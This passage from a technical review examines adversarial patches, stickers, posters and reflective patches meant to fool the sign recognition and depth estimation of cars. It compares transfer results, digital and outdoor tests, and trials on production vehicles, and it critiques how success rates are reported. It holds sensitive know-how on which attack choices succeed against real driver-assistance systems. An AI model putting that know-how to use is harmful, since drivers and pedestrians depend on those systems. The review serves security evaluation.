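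The experiments by Zhu and colleagues allow such a test, although their main comparison mixes the two cases. Their attack, AdvAD, optimises a patch on YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN and is tested on both and on SSD, another one-stage detector. Only the SSD result measures transfer to a new network. They also tried other combinations of the three networks. The table shows detection scores on MS-COCO. Lower scores mean a stronger attack, and † marks networks used to compute the patch.

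| Patch | YOLO v5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 60.1 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| Plain white | 53.8 | 45.6 | 52.1 |
| Earlier method, YOLO v5 only | 25.2† | 33.6 | 37.5 |
| YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN (AdvAD) | 23.6† | 29.3† | 32.1 |
| YOLO v5 and SSD | 33.1† | 33.9 | 21.0† |
| Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.2 | 28.3† | 29.0† |
| All three | 22.9† | 29.4† | 30.7† |

Every computed patch did far more damage to unseen detectors than white or random-noise patches did, so the patterns transferred. White patches did more damage than noise patches on all three detectors, so a study that used only noise as a control would have overstated the attack's effect by several points.

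Adding a second surrogate seems to help against some targets but not others. On SSD, AdvAD scored 32.1, compared with 37.5 for the earlier patch from YOLO v5 alone. On Faster R-CNN, the patch from YOLO v5 and SSD scored 33.9, no better than the 33.6 of the earlier single-network patch. The earlier patch also came from a different method, so the number of surrogates may not explain the whole difference.

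Zhu and colleagues also used augmentation, randomly varying the training images and the patch so that the pattern wouldn't depend on one exact view. They flipped, rotated, recoloured and cropped the images, and sometimes blanked out a square of the patch so that its effect wouldn't depend on a few pixels. Without the blanking, the attack on SSD was slightly weaker, with a score of 33.1 instead of 32.1. Adjusting the weights $\alpha_m$ during the optimisation changed the score by only 0.1. Removing the part of the loss that concerns the object's label strengthened the attack on SSD, with a score of 30.3, but weakened the attack on Faster R-CNN.

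The team printed the patches, photographed them on vehicles and beside people, and described the success rates as high. It gave no numbers for these tests, so its transfer figures come only from digital tests. The patches also targeted general objects rather than traffic signs.

### Vision transformers and foundation models

Many newer vision systems use transformers instead of convolutional networks. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels through small filters, layer by layer. A vision transformer divides the image into tiles and combines information across all of them. If adversarial patterns that fool one design did not also fool the other, older research on convolutional networks would be of little use for assessing newer cars.

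Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, report that patches transfer between models, but their method does not support that conclusion because they optimised a patch separately for each of four transformers, in 3,024 to 5,328 steps. These white-box attacks made the transformers overlook a person in an image with success rates of 40% to 99.97%, which shows that an attack technique developed for convolutional networks also worked on transformers. The closest thing to a transfer test is a single example image, in which a patch made for one transformer lowered another's confidence from 99% to 30%.

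The success rates are also hard to interpret. The patches covered 30% to 60% of the image size during evaluation, and the team left a comparison with random noise to future work. The paper gives one transformer's clean accuracy as 81% in one place and 94% in another. At the lower accuracy, the network already missed 31% of people without a patch, and the success rate includes such misses because it counts all missed people.

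In the segmentation test, patches did not transfer between convolutional networks and transformers in either direction. The score of SegFormer, the only transformer, fell by almost half with a patch made for it but barely changed with patches made for convolutional networks. Two of the six detectors in the outdoor stop-sign test, YOLOS and DETR, are also transformers, but the published average combines their results with those of the other four.

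Foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of images and then adapted to many tasks, could make transfer easier. If two carmakers built on the same public model, one attack might fool both. Pulfer and colleagues tested transfer between 18 vision foundation models, using hard-to-see changes to digital images. Transfer was mostly low and followed no clear pattern. It was more likely between models of different sizes in the same family, but even there it was not reliable.

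An attack computed on a public model remained effective when the model was lightly adapted, but full retraining removed most of its effect. Pulfer and colleagues computed an attack on DINOv2, a widely used foundation model, that cut the accuracy of an image classifier built on it to 0.2%. When they adapted DINOv2 with LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place and adds a small number of new ones, the same attack cut accuracy to 10.4%. After they retrained all the weights, accuracy under attack was 92.4%.

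This matters for depth estimation because Depth Anything V2 uses a DINOv2 backbone that its developers trained further. However, Pulfer and colleagues tested transfer to classification and segmentation, but not to depth. Their attack is also not a physical threat in its present form, since they note that resizing or flipping the image defeats it.

There appears to be no published test in which a printed pattern, computed on another network, changed Depth Anything's estimates through a camera. Kusakabe and colleagues fooled its small version with projected light, but they optimised the projection on that same network. An attacker who expected a car to use Depth Anything would not need transfer from another network, because they could compute the pattern on the model's public weights. It is unclear how much of the effect would survive the carmaker's own training.

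## From digital images and simulators to outdoor tests

An attack that works on every network the attacker can test may still fail on the road, because it must also work as a printed object in front of a camera. Some researchers call an attack physical although they tested it only in a simulator, while others print the pattern but photograph it from a metre away.

### Six kinds of test

The table orders the usual tests from least to most realistic.

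| Test | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern pasted into a stored image | Real backgrounds, often thousands of them | Printing, the light on the pattern, the camera |
| Rendered scene, for example in CARLA | Consistent perspective, motion and, if needed, the car's response | Real surfaces, real light, a real camera |
| Pattern on a screen | A real camera | Ink, reflected daylight, weather |
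| Small print or scale model | Ink, paper and a real camera | Real distances, usually also motion and weather |
| Full-size print, camera at rest | Real size, distance and daylight | Motion blur, vibration, quickly changing angles |
| Drive-by | Motion and vibration as well, on one road at one time | Other roads and weather, and the car's own software if a phone records the video |

A more realistic test is not always more informative. A simulator can show whether the car brakes, which a photograph of a printed sign cannot. Simulation also avoids risk. *Dynamic Deception* ran its tests only in CARLA because a real test would have been costly and could have endangered the pedestrians wearing the patches. Tests with pasted images can cover thousands of signs, whereas a drive-by test usually covers one or two. A screen lets an attacker try many patterns quickly, and *Fooling a Real Car with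 Adversarial Traffic Signs* used one to select patterns. But a screen gives off its own light, so it does not show how a printed pattern looks in sunlight.

Some simulator tests still rely partly on pasted images. *ALLUDE* (2026), an evaluation system for attacks in simulated scenes, describes a common shortcut in which researchers put a blank patch in the scene, locate its corners in each rendered frame and paste the pattern over it. Misplacing the corners by a couple of pixels can make the pattern look very different from one frame to the next, although a real print would stay the same. The pasted pattern is also unaffected by the scene's lighting. *Dynamic Deception* avoided pasting by editing the clothing textures inside the simulator.

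### What weakens a printed pattern

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) measured the combined loss. Patches pasted into images lowered the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66, while printed patches lowered it only to 0.90, less than a quarter of the digital effect. The paper attributes the gap to printing, which changed 99.34% of the pixels, and to short-term fluctuations in the camera image's pixel values, which occurred even in controlled conditions. The 99.34% figure measures how widespread the colour errors were, but not how large.

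Colour errors in printing weaken some adversarial patches more than others. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) simulated these errors by randomly changing colours by up to 20%. The success rate of an ordinary patch fell from 89.4% to 83.3%. The rate fell from 89.5% to 67.2% for a less conspicuous patch limited to 35% of the brightness range, and from 74.2% to 27.3% for one limited to 24%. Real printing errors could lower success rates more than this random noise, because a printer tends to shift a colour the same way wherever it occurs, so the errors do not average out.

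Bright light can erase a patch's pattern from the camera image. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, put printed patches among household objects and changed the lighting while keeping the camera's exposure fixed. Once the image was overexposed, YOLO v3 detected the objects as well as it did without a patch. Brightening the image digitally did not have this effect. An overexposed sensor records white and pale yellow as the same value, so the difference is lost before software receives the image. Automatic exposure reduces this problem in cars, but a sunlit sign in front of dark trees can still be overexposed.

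Coloured light was also hard to imitate digitally. Schack and colleagues trained a small network to find the digital colour change that best matched a coloured lamp. YOLO v3 reached a mean average precision (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.40 with the real lamp but only 0.14 with the digital imitation, so the digital test made the patch look much stronger than it was. These tests took place indoors with a single arrangement of objects.

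Outdoors, lighting affects some attack patterns more than others. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* tested its attack, DiffSign, with 60-centimetre posters at distances of up to 30 metres. The fake stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. The fake 5 km/h sign worked in at least 96.6% of frames in all three conditions.

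At long range, the pattern covers few pixels in the camera image. With a focal length of 720 pixels, a sticker 25 centimetres wide is 18 pixels wide at 10 metres and 7 pixels wide at 25 metres. How much this weakens an attack depends on the detector. YOLO v4 detected DiffSign's fake stop sign in every frame within 10 metres but in only 17% of frames at 25 to 30 metres, while Faster R-CNN detected it in every frame at all distances. Distance also weakens attacks on depth estimation. When Suryanto and colleagues moved their simulated manhole cover farther from the camera, the depth error it caused fell from 48% to 25%.

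Viewing the pattern from the side compresses it. In another test by Schack and colleagues, a 7-centimetre patch completely hid a bottle from YOLO v5 when the patch faced the camera or was turned 30° around one axis. At 60°, the detector's confidence was about 0.6, close to the 0.67 without a patch. Such steep angles matter little for most of the approach to a road sign. A car sees a sign 3 metres to the side of its path at an angle of 17° from 10 metres away and 31° from 5 metres.

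Motion blur seems to be a smaller problem at ordinary speeds. During a 10-millisecond exposure, a car at 50 km/h moves 14 centimetres. With the same focal length, this smears that sign by less than a pixel at 20 metres and by about 3 pixels at 10 metres, where the sign is much larger in the image. *TPatch* (2024) presents an attack whose patch is designed to stay harmless until a trigger distorts the image. The study measured the blur from driving at 40 to 60 km/h in low light, then applied that amount to 500 images. That blur never activated the patch. Five times as much, which the study equates with 200 to 300 km/h, activated it in 5.2% of images. These results show that driving adds little blur, but they don't measure how much that blur would weaken an ordinary patch.

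Speed can also matter for other reasons. The fluorescent ink attack in *The Fluorescent Veil* succeeded more than 93% of the time against all four sign classifiers below 10 km/h, but its success rate dropped significantly for some of them at higher speeds. Against Faster R-CNN, the success rate was 77% at 15 km/h. The paper attributes this to the quickly changing angle and reflections from the ink. Ordinary printed stickers may be less sensitive to speed, since those of Zhao and colleagues worked almost as well at 30 km/h as at 6 km/h.

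Before any network receives an image, the camera's own processor fills in missing colours, removes noise and adjusts contrast. This processing can greatly affect whether an attack works. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021), an attack tuned to one processing pipeline succeeded more than 87% of the time on that pipeline and less than 8% of the time on others. However, the attack was designed to affect only one pipeline, and it was added to the raw sensor data instead of being printed. A large printed patch probably depends less on the camera, but a test with a phone still doesn't show what a car's camera would record.

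Compression appears to weaken attacks less. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* applied JPEG compression, colour-depth reduction, noise and a median filter to digital images. In most settings the patch still caused a depth error of more than 10 metres. The median filter, which smooths out fine detail, weakened the attack considerably but also degraded the depth estimates for images without the patch.

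### Fitting patches to real signs

Printing and photographing thousands of altered signs is impractical, so some researchers have made digital tests more realistic. The largest effort for traffic signs is *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world. Each sign comes with instructions for drawing a patch onto it.

The first part of the instructions specifies how to stretch and tilt a flat patch so that it lies on the sign. Software traces the sign's outline, fits a polygon or an ellipse to it and picks four reference points, such as corners, that determine this transformation. Triangular signs provide only three points, which is enough to skew the patch but not to give it full perspective. The team inspected the results and corrected errors by hand.

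The second part concerns light. The software changes the pixel values of the patch $P$ to

$$P_{\text{relit}} = \alpha P + \beta$$

where $\beta$ is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values and $\alpha$ is the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. On a sign in shade, these percentiles might be 0.1 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Then $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.1$, so black becomes 0.1, white becomes 0.5, and the pattern keeps only 40% of its contrast.

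For comparison, Hingun and colleagues also ran a simple test like those in earlier studies. They drew one clean picture of each sign type, added the patch, and pasted the result onto street photographs at random positions and slight angles. The table shows how often the patch made a detector miss or misread a sign that it had recognised without the patch. The realistic test uses a version of the benchmark that groups signs into 11 types by shape and size.

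| Patch on the sign | Test | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 25 × 25 cm | Simple | 73.1% | 88.6% | 56.9% |
| | Realistic | 39.2% | 38.9% | 28.0% |
| One, 25 × 50 cm | Simple | 88.3% | 91.1% | 72.6% |
| | Realistic | 56.1% | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| Two, 25 × 50 cm each | Simple | 99.6% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| | Realistic | 82.0% | 86.1% | 83.5% |

YOLOF is a one-stage detector, and DINO is a transformer-based detector unrelated to the vision model of the same name. The simple test overstated the smallest patch's success rate by 29 to 50 percentage points, but the largest patch's by only 13 to 18. The largest patches are about the size of those that Eykholt, Zhao and their colleagues used, which may explain why those teams also found high success rates on real signs.

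Subtracting a fixed amount does not correct for the gap, because the sign types that were easiest to attack in the simple test were not consistently the easiest in the realistic one. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting step of the rendering, attack success rose by 23 percentage points against YOLOF and 14 against Faster R-CNN. Simplifying the perspective made less difference.

Some of the gap comes from differences in the attacker's task rather than from rendering. In the simple test, the attacker designed the patch on the same drawing that the team used to test it. The realistic test gave the attacker 50 photographs to work from, and the patch then had to work on other signs, some of them partly hidden.

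The benchmark may still overstate how well attacks work, because it adds the patch after the camera has taken the picture, so printing errors, glare and blur don't affect the patch. To check the rendering, the team photographed 11 real signs with and without a printed patch, each in four scenes with different lighting. A full perspective transform placed the corners of the patch about a third more accurately than simple shifting and scaling did. The check compared positions and colours but did not test whether a detector failed on the same images.

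### Rebuilding a scene from photographs

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, compared failures in photographs and renderings. They photographed an object from many sides and used software to rebuild the scene as a cloud of small, semi-transparent coloured blobs that can be rendered from any viewpoint. They then added a patch, meant to make a vision transformer give a chosen wrong label, to the object's surface in the rebuilt scene and stuck a printed copy on the real object. They compared photographs with renderings from the same camera positions.

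The team did this for seven objects, three of them traffic signs, with about 305 images for each. It also tried a flat overlay, which tilts the patch, scales it and pastes it onto the picture. The table shows success rates for some of the distances and angles.

| Distance and angle | Printed patch | Flat overlay | Rebuilt scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
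| 1–3 m, over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| Over 3 m, 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All images | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

For steep views from close up, the overlay predicted 60% success for a patch that almost never worked. Beyond 3 metres it underestimated success, so simple pasting does not always overstate an attack's success.

Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% agreement between the rebuilt scenes and reality, but that figure compares only the overall averages. Beyond 3 metres, success was overestimated by 15 to 17 percentage points in the rebuilt scenes, and errors in the other direction offset this in the average. Drivers need to recognise signs from much farther away than 3 metres, so the method is least reliable at the distances that matter most on a road. Yuan and Zhang acknowledge the problem at longer distances and restrict their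 main conclusions to shorter ones.

They also rebuilt 28 driving scenes recorded by Waymo, a robotaxi company, and used patches to hide traffic signs from two detectors. The patches quickly lost their effect as the camera moved away from the view the team had computed them for, and they lost it faster in some directions than in others. A car passes a sign on only one side, so moving left changes its view of the sign differently than moving right does.

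In a separate test on everyday objects, Yuan and Zhang found that patches computed without expectation over transformation almost never worked outside the original view. Random changes of size, position and perspective produced most of the improvement from this method, while blur, noise and compression alone produced almost none. They did not vary the light, so their results do not contradict its importance in REAP. They also found that penalising unprintable colours made little difference, but they tested this only in rendered images, where printing could not distort the colours.

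### The same attack on a computer and outdoors

Few recent studies report success rates for the same attack both on a computer and outdoors. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* comes close to doing so. The table compares DiffSign's success rates for a fake stop sign in digital images and on a printed poster filmed head-on from up to 30 metres away on a sunny day. The pattern was generated using YOLO v5.

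| Detector | Digital images | Printed poster |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v3 | 92.8% | 94% |
| YOLO v4 | 78.6% | 64% |
| YOLO v5 | 82.2% | 92% |
| YOLO v11 | 84.4% | 81% |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.9% | 100% |

Printing hardly weakened the attack here, except against YOLO v4. However, the comparison favours the poster because it was tested in sunshine and viewed from the front, which are good conditions for the attack. The digital rates may also cover many generated patterns, and the poster may have been one of the better ones. A whole poster should lose less of its effect when printed than a sticker, since it can use large shapes and has no real sign underneath to interfere with it.

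Zhu and colleagues tested their patches on trucks in CARLA and then in real scenes, but they published only example images for both, so the simulated and real results can't be compared numerically.

Such pairs are even rarer for depth estimation. The shape-varying patch caused an error of 19.18 metres digitally and one reported only as more than 7 metres on a real car. Cheng and colleagues measured errors of 16.84 metres digitally and 7.77 metres on the road, but the two tests used different cars. Zheng and colleagues measured 12.75 metres in CARLA and 10.21 metres outdoors on a scale model. All three results suggest that a printed attack on depth can keep much of its effect, but none isolates the loss from printing and filming.

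Other patterns did not work at all outside digital tests. *DepthVanish* reports that an earlier digital patch against two-camera depth networks, once printed, fooled neither the RAFT-Stereo network nor a commercial depth camera. Kusakabe and colleagues avoided this problem by optimising their projected pattern through the real camera from the start. No published test appears to have measured the same depth patch at the same distances in a simulator and on a full-size car.

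### How reporting choices inflate results

The choice of distance range alone can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. DiffSign's poster fooled YOLO v4 in 100% of frames up to 10 metres, 64% over the full 30 metres, and 17% in the farthest 5 metres. Reporting only the first figure would overstate the attack's success over most of the car's approach. Selecting frames has a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues found much higher success rates in their best 100 consecutive frames.

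Researchers can also select the patterns they print. *The Outline of Deception* printed only signs that had already fooled the classifier GTSRB-CNN digitally. It reports a digital success rate of 84.1% and a printed success rate of 78.3%, a difference of about 6 percentage points. But the digital success rate for the signs selected for printing should have been close to 100%, so the real loss from printing was probably about 20 points.

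A raw success rate can also be inflated by errors the model makes without an attack. In the realistic test by Hingun and colleagues, Faster R-CNN missed or misread 50.5% of signs with the smallest patch, but it failed on 20.2% without any patch.

A patch with a random pattern is a stricter control. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), a study of stickers meant to hide vehicles from overhead cameras, found that much of the stickers' apparent success in its setting came from covering the vehicle, which any object of similar size would do. The paper plainly reports that its physical test used two die-cast model vehicles, photographed from almost directly above, indoors and on a driveway.

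Many physical tests are too small to estimate a success rate precisely. *PhysPatch* (2025), an attack on language models that process camera images for driving, used ten real scenes and illustrates four of them. If an attack works in eight of ten scenes, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 44% to 97%. Counting video frames does not solve this, because three hundred frames from one drive show the same print on the same road in the same light and are closer to one observation than to three hundred.

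Outdoor tests also commonly take place in good weather. DiffSign's tests covered sunshine, cloud and night, a broader range than most, but not rain, snow or fog.

### What a physical test should report

A reader can judge how far a result applies to real traffic if the paper gives these details:

- how many signs or vehicles, printed copies and separate drives the test included, and how the team chose which patterns to print
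- the size and material of the print, its position on the object and its height above the road
- the camera and lens, its resolution and exposure settings, any compression, and whether it was fixed to the car or pointed at the target by hand
- brightness in lux, the direction of the sun, the weather and the car's speed
- success for each range of distances and angles, including failed runs, with the width of the sign in pixels
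- results from the same positions for the unaltered object and for a random pattern of the same size
- the digital success rate of exactly the pattern that the team printed, against the same network
- for depth, the independently measured distance and whether the error made the object seem nearer or farther away

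## Tests on production cars

A test on a production car usually shows only whether an icon appears on the dashboard. Each approach to a sign therefore gives one result, and a day of driving may give only a few dozen.

### Signs screened on a television

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis and colleagues at the automotive supplier Harman described what they considered the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier. They chose speed-limit signs because most commercial systems in 2019 recognised no other type. They expected fewer than 5% of their patterns to transfer to the car, and printing hundreds of full-size signs to find those few would have been slow and expensive.

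They therefore screened the signs first. Using classifiers they had trained on German signs, they generated about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs, each designed to be read as a particular wrong limit. They used only shades of grey for the changes, which people might mistake for wear or sun damage. They then showed the signs on a television and photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away, at angles of up to 45°. They labelled the photographs with a classifier of a different architecture instead of the car, because the car's sign recognition only worked while it was moving.

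Each sign's score was the share of views in which this second classifier misread it, excluding views in which the classifier also misread the unaltered sign. About 100 signs scored above 90%. The team chose a final set from these by hand, looking for high scores and a mix of faint and conspicuous patterns, and printed it at full size.

The team placed altered and ordinary signs around a test track in the Negev desert and drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, varying the time of day and the car's position within the lane. The team read the car's output from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and they did so on almost every lap.

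The 40% success rate applies to signs that had passed the screening, not to all computed patterns. If the team had printed all 100 signs that passed and 40 had fooled the car, the success rate for the whole batch of 1,500 would be 2.7%, assuming none of the 1,400 rejected signs would have worked. That is in line with the team's initial expectation. The rate would be higher if some of the rejected signs would have worked. The 40% is still relevant to security, because an attacker can also screen patterns on a television.

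The success rate also depends on how the car's reactions were scored. The car reacted to altered signs in four ways: it read the original limit, read the attacker's chosen limit, did not react, or froze its sign recognition for about a minute. Morgulis and colleagues counted only the chosen limit and the freeze as successes. They counted no reaction as a failure because ignoring an adversarial sign is a valid way for a car to deal with it. In a hiding attack, however, the attacker wants no reaction, so the success rate could be higher. The rate could be lower than 40% if the goal is to make the car read a particular wrong limit, because a freeze does not achieve that. The team could not determine why the system froze.

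The paper's text does not name the car. It also does not give the number of printed signs, so the precision of the 40% figure is unknown. If 8 of 20 signs had worked, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from 19% to 64%.

### A strip of tape on older Teslas

*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by the security company McAfee, describes tests on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both had a camera system from Mobileye, which supplies many carmakers. The researchers first designed stickers that made their own webcam-based classifier misread a 35 mph sign. When they tested the Teslas with stickers on the sign, the camera system read 85 mph. They then removed the stickers one at a time to see when the attack would stop working, and ended up with a single strip of black tape, about 5 centimetres long, that extended the middle bar of the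 "3".

The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) reports that researchers tested various stickers on the Model X 125 times over four days. With the tape on the "3", the car read 85 mph in 25 of 43 tests (58%; 95% confidence interval 43% to 72%).

Nobody had optimised the tape against a network, so it was not an adversarial patch in the strict sense. A longer middle bar makes a 3 look more like an 8, and the camera system may simply have confused two similar digits. The original stickers are better evidence of transfer, but McAfee calls their success highly reproducible without giving a rate.

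Because of the misreading, the car set its target speed to 85 mph and began to accelerate when the driver double-tapped the cruise-control lever. The driver braked at about 50 mph. According to Fortune (2020), the attack worked only if the driver switched on the assistance function and encountered the altered sign in a certain order. The researchers told The Register that a driver would probably notice the acceleration and brake.

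McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye of its findings about five months before publishing them. Neither company announced plans to fix the existing cars, but Mobileye said that newer versions of its camera system handled such cases. In what McAfee called very limited testing, a 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera did not misread the sign. The result for the 2016 cars is therefore weak evidence about newer ones.

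### Tests with a single run

Jia and colleagues tested one unnamed model, a 2021 car that did not display the correct speed limit after passing two signs they had altered. In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* (2024), Sato, Yue and colleagues tested an appearing attack on one Tesla model, using fake signs made by a text-to-image model. Both teams confirmed to Wang and colleagues that they had run each attack on the car only once.

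If a pattern works in its only run, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 2.5% to 100%, so the run does not show how often the attack would work. A missing icon may also be an ordinary recognition error. In a later test, a 2024 Nissan failed to recognise an unaltered speed-limit sign in 2 of 20 passes. A false stop sign is harder to explain as chance.

In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021), a drone also projected a traffic sign, and the Mobileye 630 PRO, a retrofit driver-assistance camera, issued a false notification about it. This result is not evidence that adversarial patterns transfer, because a projected picture of an ordinary sign does not have to be optimized against a neural network.

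### Four cars on a rooftop

Wang and colleagues tested the same attacks on four cars from a list of five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they called the cars C1 to C4 and did not reveal which four models they had tested.

The team used its rebuilt versions of the hiding attacks by Eykholt, Zhao, Jia and their colleagues. It computed each attack on two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns for a stop sign and six for a 25 mph sign. C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limits, and C2 both, so the four cars had five functions to attack. With six patterns for each function, the team had 30 combinations and ran each three times.

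The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, in 25,000 to 30,000 lux of light. The cars drove towards the sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, which was too far away for them to recognise an unaltered sign. The stop-sign attack counted as successful if no stop-sign icon appeared before the car passed the sign. The speed-limit attack counted as successful if the correct limit did not appear as the car passed, which is when these cars normally display it. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs in all three runs.

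| Car | Stop-sign patterns that worked | 25 mph patterns that worked |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 of 6 | Function not available |
| C2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | Function not available | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | Function not available | 0 of 6 |

The two successful patterns were the attack by Eykholt and colleagues, computed on Faster R-CNN, and the attack by Zhao and colleagues, computed on YOLO v5. Both hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs, but each failed against C2 when the team computed it on the other surrogate. The attack by Jia and colleagues failed against every car, although its paper had reported the highest transfer rate of the three.

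Overall, 6.67% of the combinations worked, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Two of the 12 stop-sign combinations worked, and none of the 18 speed-limit combinations did. For C2's stop-sign function alone, one in three worked. The team does not know why this function was so vulnerable, but suggests that the manufacturer may have tuned it to avoid false alarms or been slow to adopt newer network designs.

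#### How much three runs can show

Three runs are too few to estimate a pattern's success rate precisely, even when all three give the same result. The 95% confidence interval is 29% to 100% after three successes and 0% to 71% after three failures. A pattern that worked in 30% of runs would fail three times in a row about a third of the time.

Wang and colleagues argue that a few more runs would probably not have changed the results, because the car had many chances to detect the sign during each approach and the outcome never varied. They also stopped at three runs per sign because testing all 14 signs that many times took more than two hours per car. They estimated that 30 runs of each would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely.

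The overall rate of 6.67% is reported as statistically significant, with p below 0.02. But the 30 combinations come from only four cars and 12 altered signs, so they are not independent. The significance test also cannot show how the rate would change with other cars or lighting.

The low speed probably made the attacks harder. Cars commonly keep a sign in memory after detecting it once, so the pattern had to hide the sign for about five times as long as it would on a 25 mph street. Some of the 28 failed combinations might have worked at normal speed.

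#### Rebuilt attacks

A flaw in the rebuilt attacks could explain some of the failures, even though they worked about as well as the originals, or better, on the networks used to compute them. Two versions of an attack can work equally well on the network used to compute them but transfer differently to other networks, for example because one relies more on details that only the original network responds to.

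Jia and colleagues' original attack used patterns for Chinese signs, while the rebuilt version used patterns for US signs, so the rebuilt version's failure does not refute their result on the 2021 car. Still, the rooftop results show that success on one unnamed car is a poor basis for expecting success on others.

#### Maps

Map data cannot explain the failed attacks on the rooftop, because the team had put the signs up temporarily and no map contained them.

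An attack that worked on the roof might still fail on a public road if the car also uses map data. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that camera-based TSR was combined with other data sources in 12 of the 13 brands that have it, including all those they tested, but they relied on websites and manuals, which may leave out such details. Fortune reported in 2020 that manufacturers were adding map data to systems that display the speed limit. But maps can be out of date, and they do not include temporary signs.

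#### How many cars the results represent

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the TSR-equipped cars sold in the United States in 2023. This figure includes the sales of all five brands on their list, although they tested only four. If Toyota was the brand they did not test, the other four sold about 2.5 million cars, or 19% of the total. Both figures also assume that one model represents its whole brand, but manufacturers may use different cameras and software in different models.

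### Fake signs and reflective patches in 2025

Two papers from November 2025 report much higher success rates on production cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* tested DiffSign, an appearing attack, on two unnamed cars from leading brands. One poster imitated a 5 km/h limit sign and another imitated a "Children Crossing" sign. The team placed them straight ahead of the car or off to the side and drove past ten times in each scenario, on a sunny afternoon. A person in the back seat watched the displays. Between runs, the team moved the car away from the site and cleared its memory of the sign.

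The two cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs overall. The paper doesn't give separate rates for each car, so it is unclear whether one was more resistant. An appearing attack has an advantage over a hiding attack because it may need only one false detection during the approach to succeed.

The cars may have responded partly because the poster looked like a sign. One of DiffSign's methods starts with a picture of a real speed-limit sign and replaces the number with another image, such as a robot. In digital tests, images generated without the part of the loss that targets the detector worked in only 0.3% of cases for the speed limit, so optimising against the detector was essential in those tests. The team did not report a similar comparison on the cars, such as testing a sign-like poster with an arbitrary picture.

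The other test used patches that reflect headlights back towards the car. In *Trapped by Their Own Light*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025) altered a Japanese 30 km/h sign and drove a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan e-Note towards it from 50 metres away. Each car made 20 passes at 5 km/h with the patch and 20 without it.

| Car | Recognised the unaltered sign | Recognised the altered sign |
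|---|---|---|
| Toyota Yaris | 95% | 40% |
| Nissan e-Note | 90% | 25% |

Tsuruoka and colleagues give success rates of 60% and 75%, which count every pass in which the car failed to recognise the altered sign. Compared with passes without the patch, recognition fell by 55 and 65 percentage points. Twenty passes are enough to show a clear effect on both cars, but the rates are imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the Yaris's 60% is 36% to 81%.

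In the examples shown, the Yaris kept displaying the previous limit of 50 km/h, and the e-Note read the altered sign as 60 km/h. The e-Note's error is more dangerous if the driver or the car relies on the display. The comparison with an unaltered sign shows that the patch caused errors, but not whether its optimised position mattered, because a randomly placed reflective patch of the same size might also have disrupted recognition.

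Tsuruoka and colleagues write that earlier physical attacks on speed-limit signs had a 0% success rate on commercial systems, citing the rooftop tests. They overlook the results from Harman and McAfee. They also cite the rooftop study's survey as showing that 12 of 13 manufacturers rely exclusively on cameras, but the survey found only a lack of evidence that those manufacturers use other sources.

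### Why the success rates differ

The table brings together the tests with printed, taped or reflective patterns.

| Test | Vehicle | Sign and goal | Choice of pattern | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgulis and colleagues | One unnamed car | Speed limit read as another | About 1,500 screened, about 100 kept, some of these printed | Several laps | About 40% of printed signs worked |
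| McAfee | 2016 Tesla Model X | 35 mph read as 85 mph | Stickers reduced to one strip of tape | 43 with the tape | 25 successes |
| Jia and colleagues | One unnamed 2021 car | Correct speed limit not shown | Computed on YOLO v5 | One per attack | Two signs worked |
| Sato, Yue and colleagues | One Tesla model | False sign | Made by a text-to-image model | One per attack | Effect reported, no rate |
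| Wang and colleagues | Four cars from 2023–24 | Stop and 25 mph signs hidden | Three attacks, each computed on two surrogates | Three per combination | 2 of 30 combinations worked |
| DiffSign | Two unnamed cars | False 5 km/h and "Children Crossing" signs | Generated using YOLO v5 | Ten per scenario | 97% |
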